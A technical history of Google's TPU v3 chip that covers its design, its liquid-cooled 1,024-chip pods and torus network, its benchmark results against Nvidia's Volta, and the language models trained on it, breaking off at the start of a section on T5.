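# Google's TPU v3: the chip, its liquid-cooled pods and the models trained on them, 2018 to 2026

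## How the TPU v3 chip works and what it changed from TPU v2

TPU v3 is the third generation of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google announced it in May 2018, a year after putting TPU v2 into service, and kept most of the earlier chip's design. Google joined up to 1,024 of the liquid-cooled chips into a single machine called a pod, and its cloud customers could rent anything from four chips to a whole pod.

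A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The multiplication accounts for nearly all the computation. Google built TPU v3 for training, which is the process of finding the weights, but the chip can also do inference, which is running a network whose weights are already fixed.

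### Why training needed its own chip

Google's first TPU did only inference. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes the chip, which had been running in Google's data centers since 2015 and had a block of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers at its center. Jouppi (2025), a member of the design team, said in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that the chip was still being fabricated in late 2014 when its designers saw that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. The common view at the time was that a training chip would be too complicated to build.

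Training starts from random weights and repeats three steps. The forward pass runs an example through the network, much as inference does, though its first outputs are useless. Backpropagation measures the error against the correct answer and works back through the layers to compute how far off each layer's output was. The weight update adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each round usually processes a batch of examples together.

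The forward pass is less than a third of the work in training, so each example takes several times as much computation as in inference, and a training run needs a great many examples. At the 2020 Hot Chips conference, Google's engineers compared about a billion operations for an inference with 10^18 to 10^21 for training (Cutress, 2020, *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*). Training needs more memory too, because the chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass for backpropagation, and these can reach ten times the size of the weights. It also needs wider number formats than the 8-bit integers often used in inference, because it adds up a long series of tiny corrections, and a coarse format rounds many of them to zero.

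The hardest part of training is spreading the work over many chips. Inference requests are independent, so a company can serve more of them by installing more servers. A training run, however, has to produce one consistent set of weights. If a thousand chips each process a share of the batch, they must add up their weight updates after every step (an operation called all-reduce) before any of them can continue, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole run. Google could not avoid this problem by using only a few chips. Norrie, Patil and colleagues estimate in *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, the slides of the 2020 talk, that a single TPU v2 would need 60 to 400 days to train one of the company's production models.

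Google designed a chip and a supercomputer together. TPU v2 went into service in 2017. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s New Second-Generation TPU* covered its public launch that May, when Google gave the speed of one circuit board as 180 teraFLOPS (180 trillion floating-point operations per second).

Training methods also kept changing while the engineers worked. In an earlier talk, *ML* (Jouppi, 2024), the designer recalled proposing a hardwired unit for convolutions, the operation behind most image recognition, during the planning of the first TPU. The idea lasted a day, because researchers kept changing the sizes of their convolutions. A more serious change came in 2015, midway through the v2 design, when researchers introduced batch normalization, which rescales the values in a batch to a standard spread and can cut training time by a factor of up to 14. It needs a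 lot of arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, so the team widened the chip's vector unit, which works on long rows of numbers, from 128 positions to 128 by 8.

### The design v3 inherited

A TPU does the largest share of its arithmetic in its matrix multiply units (MXUs). Each MXU is a systolic array, a design from the 1970s. It has a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. The chip first loads one weight into every cell. Inputs then enter along one edge and move one cell further each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input passing through it by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from a neighboring cell, and passes the new sum along. Finished sums come out at the far edge.

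This design mostly saves energy. When a CPU multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes to control logic and to reading registers and memory. The arithmetic itself uses little. Jouppi gives 0.03 picojoules for an 8-bit addition in an older, 45-nanometer process. In the grid, the chip fetches an input once and uses it 128 times as it crosses the cells, and the running sums never travel back to memory along the way. Jouppi reports that the first TPU's 256-by-256 grid reused fetched data more than a hundredfold and cut the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

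Google made the grid smaller in v2 because many convolutions are smaller than 256 by 256 and would leave part of a big grid idle. A bigger grid does more arithmetic per byte, since its arithmetic grows with its area while its input and output grow with its perimeter. But in Google's simulations of convolutional networks, one 256-by-256 grid did useful work 22 to 30 percent of the time. Four 128-by-128 grids, which take about the same space on the chip, reached 37 to 48 percent. Sixteen 64-by-64 grids did only a little better, at 38 to 52 percent, and needed more space because the wiring around their edges began to affect their size more than the multipliers did.

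The multipliers work on a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, or bf16. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its precision, and the formats differ in how they divide up the bits:

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 (standard 32-bit) | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| fp16 (standard 16-bit) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| bf16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

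Google's engineers found that they could cut the fraction of the multiplier's inputs from 23 bits to 7 without hurting accuracy. Cutting the exponent to 5 bits, as fp16 does, made some computations fail, because values fell outside the format's range. People who train in fp16 usually get around this with loss scaling, in which they multiply the error by a large factor so that the small corrections derived from it stay representable, then divide the factor out later. Training in bf16 doesn't need that step. The products still have to accumulate in 32 bits, which the MXU does.

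The short fraction also makes the multiplier smaller. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits in the fraction, counting the implicit leading bit. That number is 8 for bf16 and 11 for fp16, so a bf16 multiplier takes about half the area and energy of an fp16 one (8²/11² = 64/121).

The format began as a way to save storage. Jouppi explains that Google's software already kept only the top 16 bits of each 32-bit number. The designers realized that hardware could multiply those shortened numbers directly and match what the existing software computed, so researchers could move a model between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and get the same results. The TPU rounds the numbers instead of just cutting off the lower bits as the software did, which helps a little.

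Inference on v2 and v3 also runs in bf16, since neither chip supports 8-bit integers. This is less efficient, but engineers don't have to convert a trained model to integers and check that it still works. Inference in bf16 is also fast enough. A language model that took 122 milliseconds to respond on the first TPU took 44 on v2 at the same batch size. With larger batches, v2 took 58 milliseconds and v3 took 45.

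In most programs on the first TPU, memory supplied data too slowly to keep the multipliers busy. For v2, Google switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of short stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Thirty-two 128-bit channels connect the stacks to the processor, giving at least twenty times the bandwidth of v1.

The chip has two cores rather than one spanning the whole die, because signals take relatively longer to cross a chip as its transistors shrink. Dozens of small cores would have been harder to program well. Each core has its own matrix hardware, a vector unit for everything that is not matrix multiplication, and a scalar unit that fetches the instructions. Each instruction is 322 bits long and can start eight operations at once. Both v2 and v3 also contain small processors called SparseCores, which handle the irregular table lookups in recommendation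 systems. Google's 2020 diagrams of the two chips omit the SparseCores because the company did not discuss them publicly for years, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

TPUs have 32 MiB of on-chip memory but no caches, the circuits an ordinary processor uses to predict which data a program will need next and keep it close by. Instead, a compiler called XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) determines in advance what goes into the memory and when. This is feasible because a neural network is a fixed sequence of operations on arrays of known size, so XLA can plan every transfer between HBM and the chip for the whole program. It can also merge neighboring operations so that intermediate results never leave the chip. On v2, the merging alone made programs 1.8 to 6.3 times faster.

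The drawback is that the chip relies heavily on its compiler, which was still new. The compiler improved quickly. In the six months to May 2019, software changes sped up TPUs by a median factor of 2.1 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models, compared with 1.3 for GPUs.

### What v3 changed, and why so little

Norrie and colleagues head their slides on v3 "The Anti-Second System", a reference to the second-system effect, the software engineer Fred Brooks's name for the habit of loading a second design with everything its makers left out of the first. In The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*, the designers call v3 a "mid-life kicker" for v2 and say they did not want to build "the kitchen sink" into it. Jouppi gives a more practical reason for limiting the changes. Most of the team was still busy getting v2 to run,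 so few people were left to change the logic.

For TPU v3, Google kept TPU v2's 16-nanometer manufacturing process and core structure. It gave each core a second MXU, doubled the memory, and raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz by tuning the chip's pipelines. In the table, the memory and peak figures are from Jouppi and colleagues, the clock rates are from The Next Platform, and the measured power is from Google Cloud's customer page, *TPU v3*.

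| Per chip | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, bf16 | 46 teraFLOPS | 123 teraFLOPS | 2.7× |
| Matrix multiply units | 2 | 4 | 2× |
| Clock | 700 MHz | 940 MHz | 1.34× |
| HBM capacity | 16 GiB | 32 GiB | 2× |
| HBM bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.29× |
| On-chip vector memory | 32 MiB | 32 MiB | none |
| Die area | | | 6% larger |
| Design power | | | about 1.6× |
| Measured power (min/mean/max) | | 123/220/262 W | |

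Google's engineers often round the gains in both clock speed and memory bandwidth to about 1.35 times, which is more accurate for clock speed than for bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues list two memory stacks for v2 in their table but four in their text. Four is more likely right, because Jouppi describes v3 as doubling the capacity of each stack. If the number of stacks had also doubled, v3 would have had 64 GiB.

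TPU v3 has twice as many matrix units (MXUs) as TPU v2, but the chip is only 6 percent larger. This was possible partly because the MXUs take up a modest part of the chip, and partly because the engineers had already laid out the same major blocks for TPU v2 and knew where they had wasted space.

The two power rows measure different things. Design power is the ceiling that engineers plan the cooling and electricity supply around, and liquid cooling is what allowed v3 to raise it by a factor of 1.6. The range of 123 to 262 watts is what Google Cloud reports chips actually drawing. The average of 220 watts is therefore no substitute for a design figure when comparing v3 with another chip's specification. (That 123 appears both as the lowest wattage and as the peak in teraFLOPS is a coincidence.)

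### The peak figure, and what counts as "a TPU"

Anyone can work out the peak speed from the design. An MXU has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, and each does a multiplication and an addition per tick, so one unit performs 32,768 operations per tick. TPU v3 has four units and a clock of 0.94 GHz:

4 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 0.94 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

The TPU v3 chip has a peak speed of 123 teraFLOPS. The same calculation gives 46 teraFLOPS for v2, which has two matrix units running at 0.7 GHz. Both figures are upper limits that assume every cell is busy on every clock cycle, and simulations of convolutional networks suggest that real programs can fall far short of them.

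Much of the confusion over TPU v3's speed comes from the word "TPU", which people use for several sizes of hardware. A chip has two cores. Four chips sit on a board, which is the smallest unit that Google Cloud rents. Google names its rental units by the number of cores, so a board is a v3-8, but in its instructions Google calls it "a single v3 TPU" even though it contains four chips. A v3-128 has 64 chips, and a v3-2048 is the full pod of 1,024.

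| Unit | Chips | MXUs | HBM | Peak, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | ½ | 2 | 16 GiB | about 62 teraFLOPS |
| Chip | 1 | 4 | 32 GiB | 123 teraFLOPS |
| Device (v3-8) | 4 | 16 | 128 GiB | about 490 teraFLOPS |
| Pod (v3-2048) | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32 TiB | 126 petaFLOPS |

The 420 teraFLOPS that writers often give as the speed of a TPU v3 chip is an early figure for the four-chip device, and is more than three times the speed of a single chip. A report on the community site of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, cites a Google talk for the figure of 420 teraflops "per unit" with 128 GB of memory, which is the total memory of four chips.

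Even then, the figures don't quite match, because a quarter of 420 is 105, not 123. By the formula above, 105 teraFLOPS corresponds to a clock of about 0.8 GHz, so Google may have published the 420 figure before it settled on the final clock speed, though that is a guess. It would fit Google's first description of the pod as having "over 100 petaflops", since 1,024 chips at 105 teraFLOPS each come to 108 petaFLOPS. The later figure for the pod is 126 petaFLOPS.

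### Did the extra matrix units help?

TPU v3 has 2.7 times the peak arithmetic of TPU v2 but only about 1.3 times the memory bandwidth. To keep its multipliers busy, a v3 chip must therefore do about 137 operations on every byte it fetches from HBM, up from about 66 on v2. A program that did fewer than 66 operations per byte would leave most of the new hardware idle, and in the worst case v3 would perform like a v2 with a faster clock.

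Google's engineers compared the two chips by running five MLPerf models and six of Google's production applications on both. The production applications included the search-ranking system RankBrain, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and models for translation and speech recognition. One production application ran 1.4 times as fast on v3, hardly more than the clock and memory improvements alone would have given. The other five and all the MLPerf models ran 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast. Norrie and colleagues give geometric means of 1.78 and 1.82 for the two groups.

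As a rough model, suppose the matrix units account for a fraction *f* of a program's running time on v2, and v3 runs this part 2.7 times faster and everything else 1.35 times faster. The overall speedup is then 2.7 / (2 − *f*). A speedup of 1.8 means *f* is one half. The program that ran 1.4 times faster would have spent only about 7 percent of its time on v2 limited by matrix arithmetic, and the one that ran 2.3 times faster more than 80 percent. The second MXU therefore helped nearly every program Google tried and was well worth a 6 percent larger die, but a typical program's speedup was only about two-thirds of the increase in peak performance.

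Large batches explain much of why the results were this good. Applying each fetched weight to thousands of examples instead of a handful lets the chip do far more arithmetic per byte, and v3's doubled memory left room for even larger batches. Google Cloud tells customers to expect the largest gains on models limited by arithmetic, and some gain on models that fit in v2's memory only by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Models already limited by memory bandwidth on v2 may gain less. If training speed on v2 was limited by how fast the host computer supplied data, it may be on v3 too.

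## The liquid-cooled pod: cooling, network and measured speed

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced TPU v3 on 8 May 2018 in his keynote at Google's I/O developer conference. He described the chips as "so powerful, that for the first time we've had to introduce liquid cooling". He said each pod was eight times as powerful as the previous year's and reached "well over 100 petaflops". He gave few other details. *Google Brings Liquid Cooling to Data Centers to Cool Latest AI Chips* (Sverdlik, 2018) inferred from a photograph that thin tubes brought liquid directly to the chips, and Data Center Dynamics noted that Google had not named the benchmark behind its 100-petaflop figure.

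Reporters filled some of the gaps by studying the pictures. Feldman (2018), in *Google Offers Glimpse of Third-Generation TPU Processor*, correctly counted eight racks of 32 boards with four chips each, or 1,024 chips. A v2 pod had a quarter as many boards, so he divided Pichai's factor of eight by four and concluded that the new hardware was about twice as fast as the old. A v2 pod had 256 chips on 64 boards in four racks, but Data Center Dynamics reported 64 chips in eight racks.

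Feldman's estimate was too low because Pichai's factor of eight was too low. A v3 pod has four times as many chips as a v2 pod, and each chip has 2.7 times the peak speed, so the pod's bf16 peak is nearly 11 times as high, at 126 petaFLOPS against about 12. Google rated the chip lower in 2018. *Image Classification at Supercomputer Scale* (Ying, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives 107.5 petaFLOPS for the v3 pod and 11.5 for the v2 pod, a ratio of 9.3. *Exploring Limits of ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar and Chen, 2020) still used the lower rating, so an early estimate of the clock speed can explain that rating only in part, if at all.

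### Why the racks needed liquid

According to Jouppi, Google cooled TPU v2 with air because the chip drew less power than v3 and air cooling got it into service sooner. For v3, Google put four times as many chips into twice as many racks, so each rack held 128 chips instead of 64. It also doubled the number of power supplies in each rack. Each chip had 1.6 times the design power of a v2 chip, so the chips in a rack could give off about 3.2 times as much heat. At the measured average of 220 watts per chip, 128 chips produce 28 kilowatts, and the rack's other equipment adds to that.

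Until then Google had avoided the problem by spreading its equipment over more floor space. In an interview republished as GRC's *When Air No Longer Cuts It*, the company's data-center chief said that floor space usually costs less than electrical infrastructure, so "you could just spread out more". A pod is harder to spread out because its chips exchange data after every training step over short, direct links, and racks further apart need longer cables.

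Google first described its cooling system in some detail in *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025). A copper cold plate sits on top of each chip's package, and liquid picks up heat as it runs through microscopic channels between the plate's fins. Pipes in the rack carry the warmed liquid to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water supply. The two liquids never mix, so Google can control the pressure, temperature and cleanliness of the liquid that reaches the chips. Pumps then return the cooled liquid to the racks, and a battery-backed supply keeps them running in a power cut.

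In TPU v3 the cold plates are connected in series, so the same liquid passes over one chip after another and gets warmer. Google therefore had to design the loop around the last chip, which gets the warmest liquid. TPU v4 connects its plates in parallel and has a valve that adjusts the flow. Unlike the v3 chip, the v4 chip has no lid, so the plate touches the silicon directly.

Water carries about 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air. StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too* reports that liquid-cooled servers take up about half the space of air-cooled ones because a flat plate replaces a bulky heatsink. Padilla and Iyengar calculate that pumping liquid to a v3 chip takes less than 5 percent of the power that fans would need to cool it, which implies that air could have cooled a single chip. They also count the chip's roughly 30 percent higher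 clock speed among the benefits of liquid, while the chip's designers credit better pipelines. Both are probably right, since a faster clock needs circuits that can keep up and also produces more heat.

Jouppi and colleagues give the v3 pod's design power as 5.6 times that of a v2 pod. Four times as many chips, each with 1.6 times the power, would have raised it 6.4 times, so the power of the other equipment presumably grew more slowly than that of the chips. The v3 pod had about ten times the peak arithmetic performance, which gave it 1.8 times the peak performance per watt.

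Google has used liquid to cool every training TPU since v3. By 2024 its liquid-cooled machines had a capacity of about one gigawatt, and StorageReview counts more than 2,000 liquid-cooled TPU pods. Google reports 99.999 percent uptime for this fleet, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Padilla and Iyengar date that record from 2020, and StorageReview dates it from about 2018. Neither separates v3 from later generations. Chips now produce much more heat. Padilla and Iyengar (2026) write in *Introducing Brazos* that new AI chips routinely exceed 1,000 watts, about four times the highest power Google measured on v3.

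Much about the original v3 loop is still undisclosed. Jouppi calls it water cooling, but the 2025 account gives no flow rates, water temperatures or additives for it. It is also unclear where the first pods' pumps were. In 2018, Miller guessed in *Google Shifts to Liquid Cooling for AI Data Crunching* that an enclosed area at the bottom of each cabinet held the cooling equipment. The system that Google showed in 2025 has six pump units, including one spare, in a separate rack, but that design had been through several generations by then.

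### The torus and the all-reduce

Google linked the chips with its inter-chip interconnect (ICI). Each chip has a built-in router and four links, one to each neighbor, so the pod needs no separate network switches. The 1,024 chips form a 32 by 32 grid. Cables join its opposite edges, making it a 2D torus in which every row and column is a closed ring of 32 chips. Most links are short and electrical, but Google used optical cables for the long connections between edges.

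The network's main job is the all-reduce, which gives every chip the sum of all the weight updates. The simplest method sends the numbers around a single ring through all 1,024 chips, which takes 2,046 consecutive transfers. Ying and colleagues found that this left the chips waiting for data to get around the ring, and used the two dimensions of the grid instead:

1. Each chip cuts its updates into 32 pieces. The chips in a column pass the pieces around their ring, and each adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. After 31 transfers, every chip holds a different piece, summed over its column.
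2. The chips in a row now hold the same piece, each summed over a different column. They cut it into 32 again and repeat the process along the row. After another 31 transfers, each chip holds 1/1,024 of the updates, summed over the whole pod.
3. The chips pass the finished sums back along the rows and then the columns, in 62 more transfers, until every chip has all of them.

This takes 124 transfers instead of 2,046. The row phase also moves little data, because each chip enters it with only a thirty-second of the total, or about 3 megabytes if the updates total 100. To keep all the links busy, Ying and colleagues started half the data on the columns and half on the rows at the same time, which doubled the throughput.

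A later refinement changed what happens between the second and third steps. At first, every chip waited for the complete sums and then updated all the weights itself, so 1,024 chips did identical work. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) reports that this duplicated work took about 45 percent of each training step in one translation benchmark. Kumar and colleagues instead had each chip update only the weights for which it already held the sums, then share the new weights with the other chips.

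The all-reduce suits a torus because each chip exchanges data only with its neighbors. Traffic between arbitrary pairs of chips is harder to handle, and the usual measure of a network's capacity for it is bisection bandwidth, the total bandwidth of the links between two halves of the machine. A line down the middle of the grid cuts 32 links, one per row. Because each row is a ring, separating the halves also requires cutting the 32 links that join the outer edges. At 70 GB/s per link in each direction, the total is 64 × 70 = 4,480 GB/s, the figure Jouppi and colleagues give.

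Google Cloud gives a bisection bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s, which would require links of 100 GB/s. Its all-reduce figure for the pod, 340 TB/s, suggests a third value. If that figure is the sum over all 4,096 outgoing links, each link carries 83 GB/s and the bisection bandwidth is 5.3 TB/s. Google's engineers wrote in 2020 that v3's links were about 1.35 times as fast as v2's 62 GB/s links, or about 84 GB/s. Google has not reconciled these numbers. By any of them, v3 has less bisection bandwidth per chip than v2, because doubling each side of the grid quadruples the number of chips but only doubles the number of links across the middle.

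The fixed cables also made the pod awkward to run. A 128-chip job needed 128 idle chips next to each other, so it could be left waiting even when the pod had enough free chips. Nobody could use a new pod until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late part held up the entire machine. Google solved both problems in TPU v4 with optical switches that can reroute the connections between racks.

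### One chip against Nvidia's Volta

Nearly all the published measurements of TPU v3 come from Google's engineers. The MLPerf benchmarks provide a partial check, because a coalition of companies and universities sets the rules and Google's competitors also submit results.

The obvious rival to v3 was Volta, Nvidia's data-center GPU at the time. Volta's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic was 125 teraFLOPS, close to v3's 123. Google and Nvidia both entered five of the same models in MLPerf 0.6, the benchmark's 2019 round. Averaged over those five models, a Volta chip was 1.9 times as fast as a v2 chip, and a v3 chip was 1.8 times as fast as a v2 chip.

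Volta could run four of Google's six production applications, and on those it averaged 0.4 times the speed of v2. The other two could not run because nobody had written the GPU code needed for their lookup tables. The speed gap reflects Google's software more than the GPU. The applications ran in bf16 on TPUs but in fp32 on Volta, where matrix multiplication is about eight times slower than in 16 bits. To use Volta's fast 16-bit mode, Google's programmers would have had to add loss scaling, and they had little reason to do so for hardware they did not use every day. The MLPerf result, which is close to a tie, is a fairer comparison of the chips.

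Google had a stronger case on cost. Volta's die was more than twice as large as the TPU's after adjusting for the manufacturing process, and a 16-chip GPU system drew 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power as a TPU system.

### How well 1,024 chips work together

With perfect linear speedup, 1,024 chips would run a job 1,024 times as fast as one chip. Google measured how close the same six production applications came to this. Of AlphaZero and the models for image recognition, translation and speech, three reached 99 percent of linear speedup and the fourth reached 96 percent.

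The other two, one of them the search-ranking system RankBrain, reached only 40 and 14 percent. At 14 percent, a full pod does the work of about 143 chips. Google attributes this to embeddings, the large tables that turn items such as words or products into lists of numbers. When the tables are spread over many chips, each chip has to fetch small entries from all over the machine. Bisection bandwidth limits this kind of traffic, which may be why these two did so badly on a network that suited the others.

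ResNet-50, a public image-classification benchmark, scaled less well than most of Google's code. Ying and colleagues trained it on a full pod in 2.2 minutes, at 77 percent of linear speedup, but Google's entry in MLPerf 0.6 reached only 52 percent. MLPerf counts the time spent checking the model's accuracy, which most researchers leave out, and requires a check after every four passes through the data to prevent cheating. On a full pod this interrupts training every few seconds, which nobody does in ordinary work. Nvidia's entry on 1,536 Volta GPUs reached 41 percent under the same rules.

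The MLPerf entry scaled less efficiently than the earlier experiment but finished sooner, in 76.9 seconds compared with 2.2 minutes, partly because it needed about 73 passes through the data instead of 90. A pod can scale well while its chips run far below their peak speed. Ying and colleagues put one pass through ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million images, at 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and their speed at 1.05 million images per second. That works out at 26 petaFLOPS, about a fifth of the pod's peak.

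Batch size also limits how well small benchmarks scale. Using more chips usually means using larger batches, and beyond a certain size the model needs more passes through the data to reach the same accuracy. For the object detector SSD, Kumar and colleagues needed 22 percent more passes when they raised the batch from 256 images to 1,024, and a further 27 percent at 2,048. They also split single images between four cores, which made training only 1.6 times as fast. Google's engineers say their own image model scaled much better than ResNet-50 because the company's production datasets are much larger.

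Google also compared the pod with conventional supercomputers. AlphaZero ran at 70 percent of the v3 pod's peak, or roughly 88 petaFLOPS. Per watt, this was about 10 times what the most efficient general-purpose supercomputers achieved on Linpack, the standard test for ranking such machines, and 44 times the result of China's Tianhe. Google's engineers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the TPU multiplies 16-bit numbers, while Linpack uses 64-bit ones. A 64-bit number has a 53-bit fraction, counting the implicit bit, against 8 bits for bf16, so its multiplier is about 44 times as large (53²/8²). Multipliers account for only part of a computer's power use, but the difference in precision could explain much of the TPU's lead. The comparison also puts the TPU at a disadvantage, because AlphaZero is a real application, while supercomputer operators can enlarge the Linpack problem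 until it suits their machine.

### Four pods in a row

For MLPerf 0.7 in 2020, Google joined four pods into a "multipod" of 4,096 chips. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a 128-by-32 grid in which only the shorter dimension forms closed rings. The optical links between pods were slower than the links inside them, so the engineers ran the all-reduce along the short dimension first, which left only a thirty-second of the data to cross between pods. Each chip's routing table had room for only 1,024 destinations, so it held routes only to the other 158 chips in the same row and column, the only routes an all-reduce uses.

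Four benchmarks finished in under half a minute. Google ran them in two programming systems, TensorFlow and the newer JAX:

| Benchmark | Training, TensorFlow | Training, JAX | Startup, TensorFlow | Startup, JAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (translation) | 19 s | 16 s | 14.5 min | 4.9 min |
| BERT (language) | 23 s | 24 s | 17.3 min | 3.2 min |
| SSD (object detection) | 28 s | 33 s (2,048 chips) | 12.9 min | 2.0 min (2,048 chips) |
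| ResNet-50 (images) | 29 s | 28 s | 8.3 min | 2.2 min |

The training times leave out startup, which took much longer than the training. TensorFlow started more slowly than JAX because one central program prepared the work for every chip, while JAX ran a copy of the program on each host computer. The times also apply only to MLPerf's tasks, which end at a set accuracy, so the 23-second BERT result is not the time needed to train a full BERT model from scratch.

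Using four times as many chips, Google ran the three benchmarks it had also run in 2019 about 2.65 times as fast, partly because of better software. At 4,096 chips, the all-reduce took 22 percent of each step for ResNet-50 and 27 percent for BERT. ResNet-50 also needed 88 passes through the data at its batch size of 65,536, compared with 44 at a batch size of 4,096, so using so many chips at once doubled the arithmetic in the record run.

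Kumar and colleagues report shorter times than Nvidia's entries with Volta and its successor, the A100. However, Google entered the multipod in the category for research and internal systems, while Nvidia entered machines that customers could already buy. Google's TPU v4, entered in the same round, trained a recommendation model in 1.2 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes on 256 v3 chips.

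## Models trained on TPU v3: BERT's successors, T5, AlphaFold 2 and Gopher

The record benchmark runs took seconds or minutes, but researchers at Google and its AI lab DeepMind also ran TPU v3 chips for days or weeks at a time, mostly to train language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its size is the number of its parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed of 123 teraFLOPS and by the length of a run gives the most arithmetic the run could have done.

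### BERT was probably a TPU v2 model

The evidence suggests that Google trained its language model BERT on TPU v2, although writers often list it among the models trained on v3. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides of them. After this pretraining, users fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a task such as answering questions. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report that pretraining took four days for each of two model sizes. The base model, with 110 million parameters, used 16 chips, and the large one, with 340 million, used 64.

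The BERT paper does not name the TPU generation. Its footnote on the hardware links to a Google Cloud post from June 2018, and v3 did not reach public beta until October, the month the paper came out. According to the notes to BERT's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, the team fine-tuned every model in the paper on a single Cloud TPU with 64 GB of memory. That is the capacity of a four-chip v2 device, half that of a v3 device.

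Nothing in the paper or the notes suggests that BERT was trained on v3. They don't prove that it was trained on v2, though, because the notes describe fine-tuning and Google's own staff could use v3 before its customers could. The difference matters when estimating BERT's training computation from its hardware, because 64 v2 chips could do at most 1.0 × 10²¹ operations in four days, while 64 v3 chips could do up to 2.7 × 10²¹.

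The units confused people from the start. Dettmers (2018), comparing TPUs with GPUs that October, wrote that the base model used "4 TPU pods (16 TPU chips)", when it used four devices, not four pods. The v3 error may come from *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019), which cites Devlin and colleagues for the claim that BERT takes three days to train on 16 TPU v3 chips. That figure seems to be for the same recipe on newer hardware. The run took about 1,300 chip-hours, against 6,100 for the original. Better software and a different batch size could explain some of the gap, but it would be surprisingly wide if both runs used the same chip.

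### Large batches: BERT in 76 minutes

Yang You and colleagues used TPU v3 to cut the training time of BERT's large version from 81 hours on 16 chips to 76 minutes on a full pod of 1,024. The obstacle was the batch size. The 16-chip run processed 512 text sequences per step, or 32 per chip. The same batch spread over 1,024 chips would leave half of them idle.

Giving every chip 32 sequences again means a batch of 32,768. With the same number of passes through the data, the model gets 15,625 weight updates instead of a million, so each update has to be larger. The usual way to enlarge updates is to raise the learning rate, a single multiplier for the whole network. But layers differ in how large their updates are relative to their weights, so a rate that suits one layer can ruin another.

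You and colleagues' method, LAMB, adjusts the step for each layer. It starts from Adam, a standard method that scales the correction to each weight by the size of that weight's recent corrections. If *w* is the list of a layer's weights, *u* is Adam's proposed update (plus a small term that shrinks the weights) and η is the learning rate, LAMB changes the layer by

−η × ‖*w*‖ × *u* / ‖*u*‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Adam supplies the direction, and the length of the step is always the fraction η of the layer's own size. In practice You and colleagues also put upper and lower limits on ‖*w*‖.

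The F1 scores in the table measure accuracy on SQuAD, a question-answering test, after fine-tuning.

| Method | Batch size | Steps | v3 chips | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 h | 90.4 |
| LAMB | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 82.8 h | 91.8 |
| LAMB | 4,096 | 125,000 | 128 | 11.6 h | 91.1 |
| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 min | 91.5 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 min | 90.6 |

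With 64 times as many chips, the 101-minute run was 49 times as fast, or 77 percent of linear speedup. For the last row, You and colleagues took advantage of BERT's two training stages, which use sequences of 128 tokens for the first nine-tenths of the run and 512 tokens after that. The pod's memory limited the batch to 32,768 long sequences but had room for more short ones, so they doubled the batch in the first stage, which halved the number of all-reduces there. The 76-minute run was 64 times as fast as the baseline, matching the increase in chips, but its F1 score was almost a point below that of the 101-minute run.

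LAMB may have mattered less than the pod. Yang You and colleagues could not get a common variant of Adam past an F1 of 88.1 at a batch size of 16,384, and concluded that it was at best hard to tune for large batches. But *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports new Adam baselines that beat LAMB's scores in the same number of steps, both at 32,768 and with the mixed batches. In June 2020, Zheng, Lin and colleagues beat the pod's time using their own large-batch method and 192 Amazon cloud machines with eight Nvidia V100 (Volta) GPUs each (*Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes*).

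Other researchers used v3 to train on more data. XLNet, a model about the same size as the large BERT, learns to predict words in many different orders. *XLNet* (2019) reports that its largest run used 512 v3 chips for about 5.5 days and took 500,000 steps of 8,192 sequences each. The run used 11 times as many chip-days as BERT's and roughly 158 GB of text, compared with BERT's 13 GB. At peak speed, the chips could have performed at most 3.0 × 10²² operations in that time.

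### T5: splitting the model as well as the data

All the training described so far uses data parallelism, in which every core holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. This stops working when the model no longer fits in a core's 16 GiB of memory. Google's chatbot Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, came close to that limit. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that each core had room for only eight training examples alongside the model.

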